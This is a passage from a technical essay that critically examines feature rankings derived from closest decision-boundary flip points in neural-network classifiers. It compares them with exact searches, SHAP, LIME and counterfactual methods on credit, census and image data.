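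The experiment with digits is good evidence that the distances are meaningful, but a ranking of features depends on the direction of each flip vector. A search can find nearly the right distance but quite the wrong direction, as happened when Yousefzadeh followed gradients to the boundary in the ship and airplane network.

Agreement between solvers is better evidence about direction, but solvers that all start at x may follow the same slope to the same wrong point. The claim that they agree also fits poorly with the comparison in Yousefzadeh's dissertation, where standard solvers stopped at more distant flip points for a large minority of the Adult Income records. Starting each search from several points would be a stricter test.

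### An exact search for small networks

For some networks, an algorithm can prove that it has found the closest flip point. *PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) presented one for piecewise linear networks. Most of these use ReLU neurons, which output zero if their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Once we know which neurons output zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The inputs that make the same neurons output zero form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

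The algorithm lists all the polyhedra and cuts any that the decision boundary crosses, so that each piece belongs to one class. It then finds the closest point in each piece of the other class, which is a convex problem, and keeps the closest of these points. To avoid testing every pattern, it builds patterns one neuron at a time and drops any partial pattern that no input can produce.

Villani and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with three layers of seven neurons. They took up to 1,000 people with the unfavorable prediction from each of four data sets, including Adult Income and the FICO records. The table compares the algorithm with two well-known alternatives, with Sandra Wachter and colleagues' search for counterfactual explanations and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small changes that fool a classifier. The second data set contains loans from Lending Club,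 an American lender.

| Search | Adult Income: average distance | Adult Income: flips found | Lending Club: average distance | Lending Club: flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE | 0.064 | 100% | 0.015 | 100% |
| Wachter | 0.687 | 100% | 0.087 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.335 | 87.8% | 0.021 | 81.9% |

On Adult Income, Wachter's search found a flip for everyone, but the average distance was almost 11 times the true minimum. An analyst who checked only whether the classification changed would not have noticed the extra distance. PICE, which finds the exact minimum, needed about a minute per person on this data set, while the other two searches took less than a third of a second. A faster version of PICE that samples polyhedra near the input took 0.7 seconds, but its average distance was 0.507.

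Villani and colleagues did not test the homotopy method, so none of this shows that it misses by similar amounts. PICE cannot check the original networks, because they use the error function, which is curved. But an analyst could train a ReLU network on the FICO records and run both PICE and the homotopy method on it. The FICO network of 2020 had only 37 hidden neurons, and the networks that Villani and colleagues used had 21, so an exact answer might be feasible. The income network of 2019 had 710, which is probably too many.

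### Flips in a learned feature space

Another way to make the search easier is to measure distance somewhere else in the network. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, looks for flip points in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. This layer describes each image by a list u of learned features, 64 of them in the network used for the study. The score for class i, before softmax, is wᵢ·u + bᵢ, so the boundary between classes i and j satisfies

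(wᵢ − wⱼ)·u + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0.

This boundary is flat, and finding the closest flip point is a convex problem that standard solvers can solve reliably. The search is also fast in much larger networks. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, reports finding a flip in about 50 milliseconds in a 1,000-dimensional feature space taken from a Swin Transformer, a large image classifier.

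A flip matrix built in this space would be of little use for ranking input features. The learned features have no names, so an auditor would learn nothing about age or debt from a large loading on the 17th of them. If no other constraint is active, every flip vector between two classes is also a multiple of wᵢ − wⱼ, so the first component just recovers the weights, as it does for any linear model. Translating a flip point back into an image requires another search, which Yousefzadeh notes may again be non-convex. Many different images can also share the same learned features.

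### Other flips at almost the same distance

Even the true closest flip point may be only slightly closer than many others. To find out how much the distance varies, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they looked for the smallest change that altered the classification, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions, all at right angles to one another.

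Paiton and colleagues mainly compared two networks with the same design, ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data to make a network harder to fool. The table shows how many images out of 100 change classification within a given distance, calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Distance | Ordinary: 1st direction | Ordinary: 2nd | Ordinary: 10th | Adversarial: 1st direction | Adversarial: 2nd | Adversarial: 10th |
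|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, a change of 0.25 along the closest direction was enough to flip 98 images, and the same size of change along the tenth flipped 89. The distance to a flip grew slowly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and most of the growth came in the first few.

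Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image, so the boundaries must bend around the images. Each image has at most nine boundaries around it, one for each other class. If all nine were flat, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the search would find at most nine directions, because any further direction would run parallel to every boundary.

They also tried 100 random directions in the space spanned by the directions they had found. The boundary was usually at a similar distance too, though sometimes much further away. These results leave out directions that reached the edge of the valid pixel range first, which happened in up to 60 percent of cases for the ordinary network.

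Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away and made it flatter, but it is less clear whether the closest direction also stood out more from the others. For the ordinary network, the first direction flipped about four times as many images as the tenth at a distance of 0.1. For the adversarially trained network, the first direction flipped about three times as many as the tenth at a distance of 1.

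The closest direction stood out much more in networks trained on handwritten digits. With ordinary training, a change of 2 along the first direction flipped about 98 percent of the digits, while the same change along the fifth flipped only about 15 percent. In the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the distance that flipped 98 percent of images along the first direction flipped 92 percent along the fifth. Whether the nearest flip is typical therefore depends on the data and the network. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not report a similar measurement for their credit networks, though it would be quite easy to make.

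When other flips are almost as close as the nearest one, a feature can drop out of the ranking because a slightly smaller change to another feature also flips the prediction. In the earlier example, the bill dropped out because the prediction flipped if age rose by 1 unit or the bill fell by 1.2.

A possible remedy is to record several flips for each input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest studying the shape of the boundary by applying principal component analysis to the vectors from one input to many boundary points. An analyst could stack such vectors for every input in one matrix, but would need to reweight them. The analysis squares lengths, so in the example the bill would get 59 percent of the total and rank first, even though changing it is the harder way to flip the decision. Dividing each vector by its squared length corrects this. The vectors then have lengths of 1 and 0.83, so age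 gets 59 percent and the bill 41 percent.

### Implausible flips

The closest flip point may also be an input that could never occur. In the credit-default data, the first client is a 24-year-old married woman with a credit limit of $20,000 and a current bill of $3,913. The network predicted that she would default. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found several changes that would each reverse the prediction on their own.

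| Feature changed alone | Actual value | Value needed for "no default" |
|---|---|---|
| Current bill | $3,913 | −$2,310,000 |
| Credit limit | $20,000 | $118,040 |
| Payment two months ago | $689 | $24,750 |

A client who owes nothing cannot default, so a bill of zero should have been enough for the network to predict no default. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary explain that the training data had no examples from which the network could learn this.

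The negative bill comes from a constrained flip point, so it would not appear in an ordinary flip matrix. Her closest flip point is less extreme. It raises her credit limit to $20,536, her payment in the previous month from zero to $3,752, and her payment two months ago to $17,213. But her bill two months ago was only $689, so her row in the matrix still describes something very unlikely to happen.

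The FICO network has a similar problem. One pair of changes described earlier moved the first person in the file to "Good" partly by *worsening* the external risk estimate, from 55 to below 29.2. No feature could flip this person's result alone, so the risk estimate must have contributed. Yet pivoted QR of the closest flip vectors gave the estimate "no influence" for either kind of flip. The network's decisions can therefore depend on a feature that the closest flips leave out. However, this is only one person, and the estimate had to fall by more than 25 points, so the network may not be very sensitive to it.

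Education in the 2019 income network is a clearer case. For flips to high income, a master's degree ranked high in the first component, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded from pivoted QR that a professional degree, such as one in law or medicine, had "no impact". A network that associates master's degrees with high income has probably learned something about professional degrees too.

The closest-flip rule could produce this result by itself. Moving to any education category adds the same distance, so the nearest flip point is in whichever category changes the score most in the needed direction. If a master's degree raised everyone's score by 1.00 and a professional degree by 0.99, every flip that raised the score by changing education would change it to a master's degree, and the professional degree would get a loading of zero.

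Pivoted QR can also give a category no weight because it is redundant. The changes across the education columns sum to zero, so the last column adds no information once the method has chosen all the others. An auditor could test whether a professional degree affects the network's decisions by changing people's education to that category and running the network again, or by recomputing their flip points with the master's degree ruled out.

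### Keeping flips close to the data

Research on image classifiers suggests that limiting the search to realistic changes can make the distance to the boundary more informative. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel's *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* tests how well the average distance between training images and the boundary predicts which networks will be most accurate on new images, using a public collection of 550 trained networks divided into eight groups.

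Ordinary distance was a poor guide, and they suspected that many of the closest flips relied on irrelevant details. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the border pixels are always black, so a flip that brightens them is weak evidence of how a network recognizes real digits.

Mouton and colleagues therefore applied principal component analysis to the training images themselves and kept the leading components p₁ to pₘ, the directions in which the images vary most. They allowed only changes of the form

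x̂ = x + β₁p₁ + … + βₘpₘ,

and looked for the smallest such change that reached the boundary. The rank correlation between average distance and test accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.66, averaged over the eight groups. In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, it rose from 0.03 to 0.80. There was one exception, a group in which it fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

These results concern distances, and Mouton and colleagues did not rank pixels. But the same restriction can completely change a ranking, even for a linear model. Suppose the weights are (3, −1), and the two features almost always rise and fall together, so the data vary along (1, 1). The ordinary flip vector is a multiple of (3, −1), which ranks feature 1 well above feature 2 and gives them opposite signs. The nearest flip along the data's direction is a multiple of (1, 1), so the features tie and have the same sign. The ordinary flip vector correctly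 describes the model's formula, but people in this data set cross the boundary in the direction of the restricted one.

A more direct approach is to check whether a flip ends up near real examples. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) counts a flip as "supported" if it ends in a region with enough training examples of the new class nearby, measured by the distance to the 20th nearest example. Gemou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces from an image or text. They then tried to flip each prediction within a fixed distance and number of steps.

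Two networks trained on handwritten digits differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in the share of predictions that the search could flip. This gap may partly reflect the scales of the two sets of embeddings, since the same distance can be large in one and small in the other. Gemou and colleagues also kept the embeddings fixed and retrained only the linear classifier from different random starting points, which avoids that problem. The share of flipped predictions still varied substantially, while accuracy stayed fairly stable.

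Distance to the boundary was a good predictor of which inputs would flip, and adding the distance to real examples of the new class improved the prediction. The retraining result is more worrying for rankings, because if two equally accurate classifiers place their boundaries differently, their flip matrices may also rank features differently. Gemou and colleagues did not measure this, and their embeddings have no named features to rank.

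The exact flips from PICE seem more reassuring at first. Villani and colleagues ran two standard outlier detectors on them, which classified an average of 89 and 96 percent as ordinary records across their data sets. For a method that proposes only real records, the figures were 96 and 99 percent. Restricting the search to polyhedra that contained real records also did not change the average distance on Adult Income and Lending Club, so the closest flips were often in regions where the network had training data.

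But these flips were extremely short, and a record that hardly changes will usually still look ordinary. In the Lending Club data, the average flip made tiny changes to 64 features at once, nearly all of them, which no borrower could reproduce. The search also treated categories as if they could take fractional values. A version of the search that changed only about three features per person found flips almost 150 times as far away, and it found none for 13 percent of people.

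### What implausible flips are good for

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary treat the bill of −$2,310,000 as a flaw in the network rather than a failure of their method. They say the network's good accuracy had hidden this flaw, and conclude that the network needs improvement before anyone uses it. The network's decision flips at that record whether or not a real client could have it. Someone trying to cheat the system may also not care whether the altered record is realistic, as long as the lender accepts it.

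This is a good defense of individual flips. An auditor who wants to know the smallest change that would alter a decision needs the closest flip point, and an absurd flip point can reveal a region where the network learned nothing sensible. A regulator may instead want to know which features separate the people a bank accepts from those it rejects. Because that question is about real applicants, inputs that resemble none of them can distort the answer. The flip matrix is suited to the auditor's question, but calling its leading features the "most influential" suggests that they are also the ones that separate accepted applicants from rejected ones.

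The defense is also weaker for a ranking than for a single flip. A reader can see that a negative bill is absurd, but a loading combines thousands of flips and does not show how many were realistic. An analyst could measure how far each flip point is from real records of the new class, split the flip matrix into nearer and further halves, and compare their first components. If both halves give the same ranking, implausible flips are probably not responsible for it. If the rankings differ, the nearer half is the better guide to how the network treats real applicants.

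## Whether other measures of importance give the same ranking

If the first component ranks features by influence, other reasonable measures should produce roughly the same ranking. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary analyzed the same flip vectors for the FICO network in two ways and got two lists with no features in common, which raises doubts about the first component's ranking.

For flips from "Bad" to "Good", Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that pivoted QR ranked the average age of accounts first, followed by credit inquiries in the last six months and the number of bank accounts close to their limit. The first principal component instead emphasized three features about missed payments and the percentage of accounts with a balance. For flips from "Good" to "Bad", the first two features in the pivoted QR ranking were the same, and revolving balance was third.

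### How pivoted QR ranks features

Pivoted QR works on the columns of the flip matrix, each of which lists the changes in one feature.

1. Compute the length of every column, which is the square root of its sum of squares, and choose the longest.
2. From each of the other columns, subtract the multiple of the chosen column that matches it best. The remainder is the part that the chosen feature cannot predict.
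3. Choose the column with the longest remainder, and subtract its best match from the columns still left.
4. Repeat until every feature has a place or nothing remains.

The result is a factorization FP = QR, where P puts the columns of F in the chosen order, Q has perpendicular columns of length one, and R is zero below its diagonal. The absolute values of R's diagonal entries are the lengths of the chosen columns or remainders.

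A flip matrix for two people and three features is enough to make the two rankings disagree.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Pivoted QR chooses A first, because A's column is the longest. A's column does not help predict B's, so B keeps its full length of 5 and comes second. C's column is exactly 0.8 times B's, so nothing remains of it once B is chosen, and C comes last.

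Without centring, the first component is (0, 0.78, 0.62), which ranks B first, C second and A last. B and C change together, and their joint squared length of 25 + 16 = 41 exceeds A's 36. Both rankings are correct, because pivoted QR selects the feature that changes most by itself and then the one that adds most to it, while the first component is the direction of the largest joint change.

Something similar may have happened in the FICO data. If the three features about missed payments tend to change together, the component combines their effects, whereas pivoted QR gains little by choosing a second one after the first. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not publish the correlations that would confirm this. Centring could also explain part of the difference.

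They do say that their influential features resemble those of an interpretable model that Chaofan Chen and colleagues built for the same data. Their examples are the percentage of accounts never delinquent, which appears only in the component's list, and the average age of accounts, which appears only in the lists from pivoted QR. Together, the lists include eight of the network's 20 features, so some overlap with another model's list is weak evidence.

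### The external risk estimate

O'Leary and Yousefzadeh conclude that the external risk estimate has "no influence" on either kind of flip. This is surprising, because FICO describes the feature as a consolidated version of risk markers. Keshtmand and colleagues, who used a random forest and loan data from another source, found that a similar summary, the applicant's credit score, was the most important feature. It changed in 76 percent of the altered applications that reversed a rejection, compared with 20 percent for the next feature, and SHAP also ranked it first by a wide margin. Because the data and model were different, this result does not directly contradict O'Leary and Yousefzadeh's conclusion.

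But pivoted QR can give a feature no influence even when the model clearly uses it. In the linear example from the first section, g = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, every flip vector is a multiple of (2, −1). The column for feature 2 is therefore −0.5 times the column for feature 1, and it becomes zero after the first step. Pivoted QR would give feature 2 no influence, although its weight in g is half the size of feature 1's. The first principal component is also a multiple of (2, −1), so it preserves this ratio.

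A zero for the external risk estimate could mean that the estimate never changes between an input and its closest flip point, or that its changes are a combination of other features' changes. O'Leary and Yousefzadeh don't report which. The constrained flips for the first person in the file showed that the estimate can affect the network's output, so "no influence" is too strong a conclusion. Counting how often the estimate changes would distinguish the two explanations, and recomputing the flip points with the estimate held fixed would show whether the closest flips depend on it.

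### Two networks for the same census data

The ranking can also change between networks, even when the method stays the same. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed the first principal component for the training records misclassified by each of two Adult Income networks. The networks were almost equally accurate, but being from the United States and being a wife ranked highest for the first, while age and weekly hours ranked highest for the second. Capital gains is the only feature in both published lists, and its coefficient is positive in one and negative in the other.

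| | 2019 network | 2020 network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 86.1% | 86.08% |
| Inputs | 107 | 88 |
| Education | Years and categories | Years only |
| Hidden layers | 12 | 6 |
| Hidden neurons | 710 | 146 |
| Weights and biases | About 57,000 | About 6,800 |
| Scale of numerical features | 0 to 100 | Not reported |

This does not show that the method is unstable, because too much changed at once. The scale alone can determine whether categories or numerical features dominate a flip vector. The two networks may also have misclassified different people. The 2019 network classified 87.3 percent of its training records correctly and got about 4,100 wrong, and another network with the same accuracy could misclassify many different records. A fairer comparison would be to train several networks with the same inputs and scale but different random initial weights, and compare their components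 on the records that all of them misclassify.

Research on other measures suggests that equally good models often rank features differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP to compare pairs of models that made the same predictions. Across 20 data sets, 76.8 percent of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8 percent shared none. Logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, made identical predictions for 200 people in the Adult Income data but disagreed on at least one of the top three features for 99.5 percent of them. Repeating the SHAP calculation on the same tree model gave the same values, so random error in SHAP does not explain the disagreement. These models differ more from each other than two neural networks do, so the disagreement would probably be smaller between networks.

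### Other measures that use gradients or the boundary

Several methods use almost the same ingredients as the flip matrix but examine the model at different points or combine the results differently.

| Method | What it computes for one input | Where it examines the model | How it combines inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip matrix | Flip vector | Closest flip point | First principal component |
| Invertible network | Gradient times displacement, for each feature | Boundary point nearest in the last layer | Separate scores for each input |
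| FIMAP | Small change that reverses the prediction | Across the boundary of an imitation model | Separate scores for each input |
| Boundary-based saliency map | Gradient | Nearest boundary point | Separate scores for each input |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | Average gradient times displacement | Line from the nearest boundary point to the input | Separate scores for each input |
| Average gradient outer product | Products of gradient entries | The input itself | Average over all inputs |

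Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, find the nearest boundary point in the last layer, where the boundary is flat. Their network's earlier layers are exactly reversible, so they can convert that point back into an input without another search. Writing x_p for the converted point, they define the importance of feature i as

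|∂f/∂xᵢ(x_p) · (xᵢ − x_p,ᵢ)|.

If x_p were also the closest flip point in input space, the gradient there would be parallel to the flip vector. The importance of feature i would then be proportional to dᵢ², so for a single input this measure would rank features in the same order as the flip vector. But the flip point nearest in the last layer may not be the nearest in input space, so the two rankings can differ.

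Zhuang and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with ten features, only three of which were informative. Both their measure and a random forest identified those three. This is easier than ranking the features correctly, but few of these methods have passed even this test against a known answer.

*FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for any classifier that trains one neural network to imitate the classifier and a second to propose changes to the input. Training rewards the second network for reversing the first network's prediction and penalizes the squared size of its changes. The resulting change approximates the smallest flip but doesn't have to stop on the decision boundary.

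Chapman-Rounds and colleagues compared FIMAP with LIME on a random forest's classifications of 2,000 points from two interlocking crescents. After reversing FIMAP's signs, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.936, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 21 degrees, which is small but can still swap two features of similar importance. The data had only two features, so the result is weak evidence about rankings of 20 or 100.

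On the Adult Income data, the imitation's accuracy was only 88.2 percent, and Chapman-Rounds and colleagues reported no comparison with LIME for that data. They also had to choose separate penalties for changing numbers and changing categories, and noted that it was unclear whether a four-year change in age or a change of race was larger. The choice of scale causes the same problem for flip vectors.

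Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, tested whether the nearest boundary point is enough to measure importance. Their boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at that point, so for a smooth boundary it has the same direction as the flip vector. For 1,500 photographs, they measured how much of each method's importance fell inside a box drawn around the object. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the share was 0.47 for both the boundary-based saliency map and the gradient at the photograph. It rose to 0.54 when they averaged gradients along the line from the boundary point to the photograph.

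In this network, searching for the nearest boundary point did not improve on the ordinary gradient, but using more points did. But importance outside the box isn't necessarily a mistake, since a network may rely partly on the background.

The two gradients were also much closer in a network with adversarial training, where the average distance between them was 0.41 instead of 8.48. Some of this difference may come from shorter gradients rather than better alignment, but the result suggests that agreement between measures depends partly on how smooth the network is.

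The average gradient outer product does not use the decision boundary. It is the matrix from principal sensitivity analysis, with any model's prediction in place of a log-probability. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use it in *xRFM* to train a model and to interpret it. There is some evidence that it reflects what a network has learned. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) compared it with a matrix computed from the network's first-layer weights and found correlations above 0.97 in four tasks with photographs of faces.

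In Beaglehole and colleagues' analysis of the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the average number of concave points had the largest diagonal entry, but the standard error of compactness had the largest coefficient in the first eigenvector. The disagreement in the FICO data is of the same kind, because pivoted QR always begins with the feature that has the largest diagonal entry in the second-moment matrix.

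Yousefzadeh and O'Leary highlighted three other features in their breast cancer network, namely the standard error of radius, the standard error of texture and the "worst area". The models were different, and the scaling may have been too, so the disagreement does not show that either analysis is wrong. But a clinician's view of what matters could depend heavily on which analysis they saw.

### Counterfactual rankings and Shapley values

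SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. The calculation starts with a background input, such as the average person, and replaces its features one at a time with those of the person being scored. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when that feature is replaced, averaged over every possible order of replacement. The values add up to the difference between the person's score and the background score.

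For a linear score with the average input as background, the Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the feature's average. Even for such a simple model, this can give a different ranking from the flip vector. Take g = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 again, with an average input of (1, 0) and a person at (1, 4), whose closest flip point is (2.2, 3.4). The flip vector is (1.2, −0.6), which ranks x₁ first, but the Shapley values are 0 and −4, which rank x₂ first.

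| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip vector | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shapley value, average input as background | 0 | −4 |
| Shapley value, closest flip point as background | −2.4 | −0.6 |

Changing feature 1 is the easiest way to change this person's result, but feature 1 does not explain why the result differs from the average, because the person's value for it is average. Feature 1 ranks first again if the closest flip point is used as the background. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) similarly proposes using altered inputs with a different prediction as the background.

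The difference can shrink when an analyst ranks features for a whole population. Averaging the absolute Shapley values gives each feature's weight multiplied by its typical distance from the average. For a linear model with standardized features, flip loadings also reflect weight times spread, so the two population rankings will usually be very similar.

Studies of nonlinear models have found anything from good agreement between measures of importance to almost none. None of the studies below applied principal component analysis to closest flip points, so they are only indirect evidence about Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ranking. In the loan data, Keshtmand and colleagues' counts and SHAP gave the same top three features in the same order, but the value of bank assets tied for fourth by one method and came eighth by the other. The rank correlations between the two methods, calculated from the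 published tables, are about 0.75 for the loans and 0.77 for the traffic accidents.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found much less agreement in the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. It used DiCE, a program that generates several different flips for each input, and scored each feature by how often the flips changed it. The correlation between these scores and those from LIME or SHAP stayed below 0.25 and was sometimes negative. LIME and SHAP agreed with each other on all three of the study's data sets.

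*CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) compares four methods by the proportion of their top four features that they share. Its own method generates 50 altered inputs that flip the prediction and 50 that do not, and ranks a feature higher the less its values overlap between the two sets.

| Pair of methods | Diabetes data, logistic regression | Heart disease data, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | 0.84 | 0.69 |
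| DiCE and SHAP | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| CID and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| CID and DiCE | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The diabetes data have eight features, so two random lists of four would share half their features on average. By that standard, CID hardly agreed with SHAP. The two methods based on altered inputs agreed even less with each other, so there is no single measure of "counterfactual importance" to compare with SHAP.

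Methods that start from the same flip agree more. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compared two ways of dividing a single change of outcome among the features. The two gave the same order in 87.7 percent of cases, and in an example from the German Credit data they agreed on the top feature and differed only in the order of those below it. Much of the disagreement in the other studies may therefore come from the choice of comparison point rather than from how a method assigns credit.

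A close match with SHAP would not prove that a flip ranking is right. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs of sampling-based versions of SHAP could give different top features for the same input, especially in a data set with 278 features. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between two versions of SHAP and LIME as a sign that an explanation is robust. This is reasonable up to a point, but methods with similar assumptions can produce the same error.

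### Tests that could decide between rankings

An analyst can hide the top-ranked features and see how much the prediction changes. Conti and colleagues replaced features with their averages one at a time, starting with the most important, and recorded the average drop in the probability of the original prediction. On the diabetes data, the average drop was 0.54 for CID, 0.13 for SHAP and for LIME, and 0.05 for DiCE, where a larger drop is better. On the heart disease data, CID and LIME were about equal, and DiCE again came last.

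This test suggests that counting how often a feature changes is a fairly poor guide to what a model uses, at least with DiCE's flips. But the margins of error on the diabetes data were wide, at ±0.26 for CID. The heart disease scores are also as high as 1.8, which is impossible for an average drop in probability, so Conti and colleagues may have published sums instead, though that would not change the order of the methods. Replacing values with averages can also create unrealistic people, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that it may bias the results.

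Retraining without the top features tests whether a new network needs them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did this almost by accident when they dropped three redundant features from the FICO data. In a network trained on all 23 features, these three had the most influence on flips. Yet test accuracy rose from 70.79 to 72.90 percent without them. The gain is about 44 more people classified correctly and may partly be luck, but accuracy clearly did not drop by much. The top features in a flip ranking can therefore be unnecessary to a new network.

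Duplicated features help explain how this can happen. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and a network's score is x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) − 1. The value of c doesn't affect the prediction for anyone in the data. But the flip vector is proportional to (1 + c, −c), so feature 2 has no influence when c = 0 and nearly as much as feature 1 when c = 5. An auditor can't use retraining to find out which of these networks they have, because retraining replaces the network.

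Artificial data in which the important features are known make a better test, provided the analyst also knows how the model uses those features. Beaglehole and colleagues used a formula in which features 1, 3 and 5 matter when feature 0 is positive, and features 9, 11 and 13 matter otherwise. Their method split the data on feature 0 and then found the right features in each half. A single ranking of all the inputs could at best list the seven relevant features, without showing that different ones matter for different groups. An analyst could remove any doubt about what the model had learned by computing closest flip points directly from such a formula instead of training a network.

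For a real network, the most direct test of a flip ranking is to hold the top-ranked features fixed and measure how much further away the boundary becomes. For a linear score with weights w, this multiplies the distance by |w|/|w′|, where w′ contains the weights of the features that can still change. In the example g = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, fixing feature 1 multiplies the distance by 2.24, while fixing feature 2 multiplies it by 1.12.

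Yousefzadeh and O'Leary could apply this test to the disputed FICO lists using constrained flip points, which they already know how to compute. For everyone classified as "Bad", they would first fix the three features from pivoted QR, then instead fix the three with the largest loadings in the first component. The list whose features, when fixed, left the boundary further away would be the better guide to which features the closest flips depend on, at least on the scale they chose for measuring distance.

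## Whether the ranking shows causes

Even a ranking that passed this test would only describe which features the network's closest flips depend on. When a feature is labeled "influential" in an audit, readers can easily infer more than that. If revolving balance ranked high in the FICO data, they might draw any of three causal conclusions, and each would need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
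|---|---|---|
| About the model | Entering a lower balance in a record changes the network's output | Running the network on edited records |
| About the world | Lower balances make people more likely to repay | An experiment that changes people's balances, or a well-supported causal graph combined with data |
| About acting | A person who pays down the balance will move from "Bad" to "Good" | A causal model of how paying it down changes the person's other features, and a run of the network on the result |

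Neither a trained network nor a flip matrix contains a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

### Editing the inputs of a network

Flip points best support claims about the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two normally match, but anyone can enter different numbers and see how the algorithm responds. In causal inference, this is called an intervention, which means setting a variable directly instead of letting its usual causes determine it.

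A flip vector is an intervention on several inputs at once. An auditor can enter a record slightly beyond the closest flip point and see the classification change. Few causal claims are this easy to check, because the auditor can run the same network on both versions of the record, keep every other input identical, and get the same answers every time. In a medical trial, patients differ in ways that nobody measured, and researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time.

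Janzing and colleagues show why it matters that the inputs are actually changed. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs are always equal in the data, and a model outputs the first. Some versions of Shapley values fill in a missing feature with its expected value given the known features. Because the second input determines the first in the data, these versions give the second half the credit, although the model doesn't use it. Drawing missing features from their overall distribution simulates an intervention and gives the second input no credit. Janzing and colleagues also found that this approach was more accurate than the other on linear formulas, where the correct credit is easy to calculate.

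Flip vectors pass the same test. If the boundary is at x₁ = 0.5, the closest flip changes only x₁, so the second input gets a loading of zero. Ranking the inputs by correlation with the output would produce a tie.

### Joint changes and single features

A loading may describe a real effect on the model that the feature has only in combination with others. Suppose two features cannot be negative, and a model's score difference is g = x₁x₂ − 1. For someone at (0, 0), the closest flip point is (1, 1), so both features get a loading of 0.71. But raising only one feature, by any amount, cannot flip the decision because the product stays at zero.

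The model g = x₁ + x₂ − 2 gives this person the same closest flip point and the same loadings. In this model, raising either feature alone to 2 can flip the decision. In both models, the loadings correctly describe how the score responds at the flip point, where the features matter equally, but they do not show how changing each feature from its value in the person's own record could affect the decision.

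For the first person in the FICO file, the closest flip lowers the revolving balance considerably, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that changing the balance alone could not flip the result. Changing any other single feature also failed, as did changing the balance together with the installment burden, the other feature on the same scale.

Of the 29 pairs that flipped the result, 13 included the number of months since the last credit inquiry (not counting the past week), which the closest flip hardly changes. One of these 13 pairs combined no inquiry for more than six months with no past delinquencies.

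In one of the published pairs, the flip point does not seem to be the closest one. According to the explanation report for this person, the prediction changes to "Good" with more than 20 satisfactory accounts and an average account age of more than 96 months. The person has 20 accounts with an average age of 84 months. Read literally, this means that 21 accounts and an average of 97 months would be enough. The published flip point has 24.1 accounts and an average of 105.6 months, and it also changes three other features, so it would be further from the person's data however the features are scaled.

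Either the report is wrong or the solver missed a closer flip. Running the network on the edited record would settle the question in seconds, since claims about the model can be checked directly. The report also mentions the months since the most recent account opened, a feature that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had removed from this network, so parts of the report may describe a different network.

To support a claim about a single feature, an auditor should use constrained flip points to change that feature alone for many people, and report how often the decision flips and how large a change it takes. Changing features in pairs would then show which ones affect the decision only in combination. These tests don't require knowledge of causal relationships in the real world.

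### A feature that helps the model but has no link to the outcome

Claims about the world are much harder to support, because a model can depend heavily on a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One channel picks up a brain signal s mixed with noise n, such as a heartbeat, and a second channel picks up only the noise:

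x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n.

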